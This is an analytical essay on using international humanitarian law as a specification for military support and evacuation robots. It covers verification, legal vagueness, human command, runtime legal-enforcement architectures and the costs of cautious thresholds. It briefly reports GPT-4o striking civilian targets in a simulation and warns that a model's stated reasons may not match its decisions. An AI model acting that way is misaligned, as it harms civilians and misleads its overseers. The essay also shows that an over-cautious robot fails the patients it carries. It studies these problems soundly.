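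The scoring method in *REBAR* can give a drone a higher score for doing worse, as the paper's worked example shows. In the first run, the drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. Its score is the lowest of these, 30, with a confidence of 100 percent. In the second run, it fails the easiest check. The system leaves out the failed check, so the score rises to 50, the lowest remaining difficulty, while the confidence falls to 66 percent.

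Diller and colleagues point this out, and they chose the method because it records successes and failures separately. It works as long as everyone reads the two numbers together. A procurement officer who sees the average score of 40 without the 83 percent confidence could prefer a drone that fails the easy checks. The scores are also weak evidence of legal compliance. Finding a vehicle in the rain tests perception, and a drone could pass that test every time even if its operators broke the law by sending its reports from a medical flight to the artillery.

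### What a proof can show

Tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A separate program can check each step of the proof. Writing such proofs by hand is too slow and expensive for most software, but AI models can now do some of the work.

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification states the law correctly. If engineers had coded the reversed proportionality test exactly as printed, a proof could confirm that the code matched the test, and the program would still reject tomorrow's small bomb.

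Proof tools can still help find bad specifications if lawyers supply simple statements that any correct version must satisfy. For example, a strike that passes the proportionality test must also pass if its military advantage rises and the civilian harm stays the same. A lawyer can check that statement without reading the code. An attempt to prove it for the printed formula would fail, and a suitable tool could return the two small bombs as a counterexample. Kwik and colleagues called for "formal and legal verification" of all their tests, and a combined check should catch errors like the reversed inequality.

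This method suits supply and evacuation robots well where their duties are rules. Engineers could prove that the software switches on a red cross display only when the robot has a current medical assignment and the cargo lock is closed, or that it never starts the motors while the loading sensor detects a person. They could also prove that a triage program never reads the field that records a casualty's nationality. The program might still infer nationality from other data, so the army would also need the swapping test.

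Recognising a wounded man is different, because nobody can write down exactly what every wounded man looks like to a camera. Kwik and colleagues therefore want statistical tests for the parts of a system that perceive and predict, and formal verification only for the parts that reason. Even the reasoning parts depend on true inputs. If a soldier hides grenades in a box of bandages and the inspector misses them, the software will work as its designers proved it would and wrongly switch on the red cross.

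## Whether the law is an adequate specification

A proof or a test can show only that a machine meets its specification. An army that uses IHL as the specification for a supply or evacuation robot also relies on the claim that engineers can build and test the robot against IHL, and that a robot that passes will behave acceptably. Four premises support that claim.

| Premise | Meaning | A case that strains it |
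|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The law gives answers definite enough to test | Whether a ten-minute detour is "feasible" |
| Coverage | The law has rules for what the machine does | Which of two friendly units gets the last batteries |
| Sufficiency | Whatever the law permits is acceptable | Driving past a stranded civilian who is not hurt |
| Addressee | A machine can do what the law requires of people | Not leaving the wounded "wilfully" without care |

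Engineers have nothing definite to build if either determinacy or the addressee premise fails. Even if both hold, a failure of coverage or sufficiency could let a robot pass every test and still behave badly.

### Why following the law is hard

Ronald Arkin argued that armies should build autonomous weapons if these would obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do. In a reply, Schieman, of the US Military Academy, disputes that the law is determinate. Schieman agrees that an acceptable weapon must at least be able to follow the law, but thinks people underestimate how hard this is because they do it so easily themselves. Schieman's argument has three parts, and each also applies to a robot that carries a stretcher.

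Legal rules vary in how much they leave to interpretation. They fall between a computer instruction to write 0 whenever the value is 1, which leaves nothing to interpret, and a principle such as "treat people with respect", which covers countless situations without spelling out any of them. They also vary in whether they require an act, forbid it or only permit it. A supply robot's software would need to handle the flat ban on using neutral flags, the open-ended duty of constant care and the permission to use camouflage, without treating that permission as an instruction.

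Legal terms are also vague. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air. Schieman points out that this rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and very permissive if it is low. Adding words may not fix this. A parent who tells a child not to hit people probably means "unless someone is hurting you", but changing the rule to "don't hit people unless strictly necessary" doesn't make it precise, because "necessary" is also vague.

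The third difficulty is that rules rarely apply one at a time. Schieman's example is an unmarked civilian vehicle carrying wounded people. The First Geneva Convention provides for the red cross emblem so that the wounded get help. But in counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that appeared to be providing life-saving care. Commanders allowed this because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a clash. Schieman considers these orders legally justifiable because the vehicles displayed no emblem, but notes that the vehicles seem to deserve protection for the same reason the emblem exists. To decide such a case, a machine would have to weigh the treaty, its purpose, the local orders and the enemy's habits together.

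Schieman's legal conclusion is open to doubt because, as with an unmarked evacuation robot, a missing emblem does not by itself make the vehicle a lawful target. If someone who has studied the problem at a military academy can give the emblem too much weight, a program that looks up one rule at a time will do worse. A support robot could face a similar conflict if the crew were under orders to avoid unknown vehicles and the robot's camera showed wounded people in an unmarked van.

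### Whether outward compliance is enough

A machine may not need to follow rules in Schieman's demanding sense. A commander wants the robot to stop beside the wounded man and may not care whether it understands anything. Schieman has some sympathy for this reply and does not claim to refute it, but raises two doubts.

One doubt is philosophical, that a machine could comply with the law without following it. Someone who wears shoes while typing in an office complies with a possible rule that typists must wear shoes, but isn't following it, because the rule does not explain the behaviour. The difference matters in criminal courts, which consider what a defendant intended as well as what happened. The other doubt is practical, that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians without learning that the ban has no exceptions. Nobody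 could detect this by inspecting the machine, and the machine might fail as soon as conditions differed from its training.

The philosophical doubt, whether a machine can follow the law or only comply with it, matters little for a robot that attacks nobody. An overloaded lift stays still because its makers accept a rule about weight, even though the lift itself does not. Similarly, a robot's crew and designers can follow the law by using a machine that only complies with it. The practical doubt is more serious, because an army that cannot tell what its robot has learned does not know whether the robot will stop for the next casualty.

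Schieman wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT, and language models have since changed that practical case. Larger networks gained new abilities sooner than anyone expected, as Schieman had allowed they might. The trained machine Schieman described had no explicit representation of the law, but a developer can now put the text of the Protocol into a model's instructions and have the model name the rule it is applying. Models also handle loose wording and unfamiliar situations far better, and the best of them handled most of the legal problems in the *WARBENCH* scenarios.

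A model can still break a rule it knows, as GPT-4o did when it struck civilian targets in Drinkall's simulation. A model's written explanation is also output, and may not describe what produced the decision. The small models that fit on a robot's own computer did far worse than the large ones. Schieman's worry about hidden exceptions therefore still applies to the machines most likely to work out of radio contact.

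Even a highly capable model cannot find an answer that the law does not contain. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, explain that states deliberately left many rules general because war is unpredictable. Software that verified targets would need a number for the required certainty, but nobody agrees whether a high level means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The rules that apply to rescue work are also imprecise. A wounded enemy who has stopped fighting has a right to protection, but whether they have stopped depends on what a reasonable fighter would think in the circumstances.

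Engineers can test software against a standard of reasonableness if they accept that some cases have no single right answer. Suppose lawyers from several countries review 500 scenarios for an evacuation robot and agree on 420 of them. The engineers could mark the software right or wrong on those 420 and require it to call an operator on the other 80. This would catch a program that does something no reasonable officer would do. It works less well if the disputed cases are the ones that come up most often in practice, or if the army picks only lawyers who agree with it.

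### Tasks the law barely covers

Much support work raises no question of IHL. Sari and Evans write that software for optimising supply chains or scheduling vehicle maintenance "is unlikely to engage any law of armed conflict rules". That is surely right for a program that decides when to change a truck's oil, but one that sends a convoy through a market town at noon may engage those rules. They recommend looking at each system's task, its effects and what happens to its output, and that test would identify the convoy program as one that needs legal scrutiny.

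Other sources have to supply what IHL leaves out.

| Decision | What IHL contributes | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which friendly position gets the only load of batteries | Nothing | Orders |
| How close a robot may drive to the soldiers loading it | Almost nothing | Safety standards |
| Whether to move a patient who wants to stay | A duty of care and humane treatment | Medical ethics |
| How long to keep video of people's homes | At most, constant care | Human rights law on privacy |

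Orders are the most natural supplement to the law, since armies already use them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. Subordinates must obey, but they may interpret their orders and depart from the plan when they have to. The article cites Goose Green, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. The alternative was mission orders, which set a goal and leave the method to those carrying them out. Orders therefore work partly because the soldiers who receive them fill in what the commander forgot. A robot told to deliver batteries to a trench by noon may unload them there even if the platoon left at eleven. Its commander has to foresee more, or the robot has to report that nobody is there.

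Safety standards include numbers that IHL lacks, such as stopping distances and maximum speeds. But peacetime standards commonly treat stopping as safe, and it is unsafe when enemy drones are overhead.

Additional Protocol I itself refers to medical ethics. Article 16 forbids punishing anyone for medical work that is compatible with medical ethics, or forcing medical staff to act against it. But those ethics assume a clinician who can talk to the patient, so the army has to put a clinician in contact with the patient by radio or decide beforehand what the robot does when a patient objects.

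Human rights law continues to apply in wartime and protects a state's own soldiers as well as civilians, although governments disagree about how far it binds their forces abroad. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* leaves human rights law outside its analysis and treats ethical concerns as additional to the legal requirements. IHL has more rules on weapons than on other military AI, so if it needs these supplements for weapons, it also needs them for systems that are not weapons, such as a delivery robot.

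These sources can also conflict. A safety standard might require a robot to stop for an obstacle when its patient's condition requires speed and its orders require radio silence. IHL settles only some of these conflicts. It does not establish, for example, whether helping a dying prisoner takes priority over delivering ammunition. An army has to write its own order of precedence for such cases. If the specification does not include one, the engineer will invent it.

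### A minimum agreed between enemies

*Out of the loop*, an article on autonomous weapons, describes the law of armed conflict as a balance between a state's interest in fighting effectively and its interest in limiting harm. The law has never been meant to ensure a fair fight. States accepted this balance knowing it would bind them in wars they badly wanted to win, so the law permits much that an army may not want its machines to do.

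It is hard to find a rule that required anyone to send a robot to rescue Antonina Horuzha near Lyman before she fell and arguably became someone in need of medical care. The Ukrainian crew rescued her because they thought they should. Software written only to meet IHL could have recorded an elderly civilian on the road, steered the next delivery safely around her and passed every legal test.

IHL can also be stricter than what soldiers feel is right. Many would think it natural, even admirable, to bring in a wounded friend before a more urgently wounded enemy, but the First Geneva Convention forbids it. An army that replaced this rule with its soldiers' sense of loyalty would lower its standard while believing it had become more ethical.

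Sari and Evans insist on keeping the two separate for a similar reason. Human-centricity is one of the British Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI. The ministry's guidance calls for an assessment showing that effects on people, including those the armed forces target, are "as positive as possible" and that any negative effects are justified. Sari and Evans ask whether this makes it harder to use force against a lawful target when AI is involved. The law permits such attacks, and the guidance does not explain how the principle affects that permission.

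That puzzle does not arise for a supply robot, because it has no targets. For support work, an army can safely add requirements that narrow what the law permits, such as a lower speed near houses. It can also add duties, such as offering stranded civilians a lift, as long as these never displace a duty the law already imposes. For example, a robot with one place left must give it to a wounded prisoner rather than a tired but healthy civilian.

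### Rules addressed to people

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law works only through human decisions. Some rules also refer explicitly to people, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may perform technical tasks, but a person who understands the context must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

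Sari and Evans disagree. They think people may let machines make both factual and legal determinations unless a rule expressly or implicitly forbids it, as long as the machine does the task, and people use the result, in compliance with the law. They accept that current technology may not be able to make the harder judgments lawfully, above all those about proportionality.

The disagreement is much smaller where nobody uses force. The ICRC limits its analysis to systems that select and strike targets, excluding decision-support software and weapons that are autonomous only in navigation. Its textual argument is also weaker outside attacks. Article 57(1) does not mention planners, and Article 15 of the First Convention places the duty to collect the wounded on the parties to the conflict, who can use a machine to carry it out just as they can use a stretcher. The ICRC's other argument, that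 the law works through people, shows that somebody must answer for the result, but not that somebody must approve each movement of the machine.

Some decisions in support work still need a person, such as assigning a robot to medical transport. Whenever the radio works, a person should also decide whether to leave a casualty behind, because that choice depends heavily on context and may be irreversible. But a robot should be free to stop for a child without asking anyone.

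McFarland argues in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) that the systems that raise legal difficulties are those programmed to make decisions that the law regulates. These systems shift control of those decisions, and responsibility for them, from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system. The law regulates the choice of which patient boards the vehicle, for example, but not the choice of gear. The rules on treating the wounded assume a medic at the scene. If a developer's settings decide who boards, the person with the most control over the choice may have made it in an office a year earlier, knowing nothing about the patients.

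Words that describe a state of mind are the hardest to apply to machines. Article 12 of the First Convention says that the wounded "shall not wilfully be left" without medical help. A robot has no will, so it would pass a literal test even if it drove past a dying man. Engineers have to replace the word with something observable, such as how often the robot reports a casualty within its camera's view. Wilfulness then has to be judged in the people who use the robot. If officers knew that it missed a third of the wounded at dusk and sent it out at dusk anyway, with no other way of finding them, a court could reasonably consider what the officers knew and chose.

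None of this requires a new legal status for robots. *Meaningful human command* treats a device as under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. That condition is easy to meet for one robot with one operator, but harder when a logistics officer sends out forty robots on a schedule that a contractor's program generated.

### The case for using the law anyway

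IHL has several advantages over any company's code of ethics, the first being that both sides share it. Sari and Evans count 159 states in favour of the 2024 UN resolution that applied international law to military AI, with two against and five abstentions. A Russian soldier who surrenders to a Ukrainian robot has some idea what should happen next because Russia accepted the same rules, but has no reason to know or trust the robot maker's values statement.

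The law is also public, so an aid agency, a journalist or the enemy can compare a robot's conduct with the text. It has been applied in many wars, and courts, military lawyers and the ICRC have argued over cases that a design team might not think of, such as a wounded man who still has his rifle.

Someone who rejects IHL as too vague would have to reject most ethical principles for the same reason. The ethical standard "as positive as possible" is no easier to test than the legal standard "feasible", and it lacks the decades of manuals and judgments that show how people have applied the legal one. An engineer can also check some legal rules directly, including the bans on misusing emblems and on choosing patients by nationality.

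Finally, IHL binds the army whatever specification it chooses. If engineers built a robot to some other standard, lawyers would still have to check it against IHL, and the army would pay for any changes. The specification should therefore include IHL and add requirements to address the gaps in its coverage and sufficiency.

### From legal duties to engineering requirements

That checking often comes too late, according to Sari and Evans of the University of Exeter. In Britain, companies increasingly develop military AI with private money and then offer the finished product to the armed forces. IHL does not generally oblige them to design products that armed forces can lawfully use. Article 36 reviews do not cover every system, and they may begin only when the design is nearly complete. If a problem emerges then, the Ministry of Defence must choose between an expensive redesign and the risk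 of breaking the law.

The ministry's directive on AI gives developers little legal guidance. Its section on law and ethics has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. It directs companies to obtain their own legal advice, which Sari and Evans consider backwards, because a company cannot decide what Britain's obligations are. Most British AI firms are also small and have no expert in the law of war.

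Sari and Evans want the ministry to settle its own interpretation of the law, turn it into performance requirements for particular uses, and tell companies about them early. They also want a central legal team with enough staff to advise firms new to defence. Some of this work has begun, including a revision of Britain's military manual, but the legal section of the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners was still unpublished when they wrote.

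The proposal is sensible, but it describes a process rather than a finished requirement. A requirement for an evacuation robot might read: "At dusk, detect a person lying 20 metres away in at least 95 of 100 trials, and alert the operator within five seconds." These figures are invented, but a company could design a robot to meet them. The ministry, which is responsible for Britain's compliance, would have to defend the choice of 95. A ministry that took the remark about logistics software too literally might never write such a requirement for support machines. Setting figures nationally would also make the law slightly less uniform between countries, since an allied army might choose 90.

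*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes enforcing requirements while a machine is working. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture registers each system to a responsible legal person or organisation and attaches machine-readable orders and legal limits. A separate component checks each governed action before it happens and allows it, denies it, refers it to a person or forwards it to a central server with more information. The commander's judgment is "written in advance", as when an investor sets the prices at which a broker may buy and sell.

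In the paper's fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains where it is likely to lose radio contact. An officer approves a mission plan in the usual military format, with some paragraphs paired with programmable clauses. A chip in the drone applies four of these clauses and blocks any manoeuvre they don't allow, with or without a radio link. A server applies two more to the drone's records after the link returns. If headquarters cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the drone receives the cancellation when it reconnects. Until then, it may act only within the plan's limits.

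A "semantic evaluator" handles vague standards by comparing the proposed action with the standard in ordinary language. If the action satisfies a fixed clause but seems inconsistent with the standard, the system can refer it to a person. A learning component may use that person's decisions in such cases to make the system more cautious, but never to give it more authority.

This is better than leaving the law to a programmer's private assumptions, because a named officer approves the limits and the system records each decision. But it has weaknesses for rescue work. The programmable clauses, as the paper describes them, state which acts the order permits or forbids and what notice it requires. A duty to act does not fit this form easily. If the drone finds an injured climber just as its authority expires, the architecture has a clear way to stop the mission but no equally clear way to require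 the drone to stay and signal. The officer would have to foresee the case and extend the limits for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that poorly drafted clauses can do more harm than they prevent, and that the clauses do not constrain anything they omit.

The architecture also relies on layers of safeguards. Three checks that each miss one unlawful act in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent. But if all three rely on a camera that cannot detect a casualty under snow, they will all miss that casualty. The paper notes this risk and recommends separate mechanisms, models and organisations. Simulations comparing the architecture with existing controls are under way but have no available results yet, so its effect on harm is unknown.

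### Cautious thresholds and what they cost

Where a legal standard gives no number, engineers can choose one strict enough to satisfy every reasonable interpretation. If lawyers cannot agree whether a weapon needs a certainty of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, the army can require 0.98. The army will then lose some military advantage because the weapon will not fire at some lawful targets, but IHL does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target.

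A support robot often has no such safe side, because it has duties to several people at once. Suppose an evacuation robot stops whenever an object ahead might be a person, and each needless stop delays the patient by two minutes. Every ten minutes of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point. Suppose also that someone is in the robot's path on one in 50 trips along an open track and on every trip through a town. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats every collision as fatal.

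| Robot stops if the chance of a person is at least | Share of people missed | Needless stops per trip | Patients lost to delay, per 1,000 trips | People hit on open tracks, per 1,000 trips | People hit in towns, per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 6 | 12 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 30 | 60 | 0.02 | 1 |

The strictest threshold results in the most deaths both on open tracks and in towns, even though it seems to follow the duty to spare civilians most carefully. On open tracks, moving from 50 percent to 1 percent saves fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 trips and loses 58 more patients. In towns, the middle threshold results in the fewest deaths, 17, compared with 22 for the loosest and 61 for the strictest. Adding patient and pedestrian deaths together assumes that they count equally and that an army may trade one risk against the other.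 IHL does not settle either assumption for the engineer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* addresses a commercial version of this problem. If a safeguard restricts a machine too much, the responsible party may break a contract, so the paper proposes limiting how far the learning component can narrow the machine's authority. An evacuation robot needs a similar limit because a robot that hardly moves does not take "all possible measures" to collect the wounded.

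Designers can make caution less disruptive. The robot could slow down for a doubtful object instead of stopping, or an operator could look at the picture and dismiss a false alarm in five seconds. Both are precautions, and if they are feasible, the army should take them before it loosens a threshold. For a load of batteries that nobody needs until evening, the 1 percent setting may be right after all, provided the robot does not keep stopping beside occupied houses. The same robot therefore needs different settings for different loads and places. A named officer should approve each setting, and the crew should confirm which one is active before the robot leaves.
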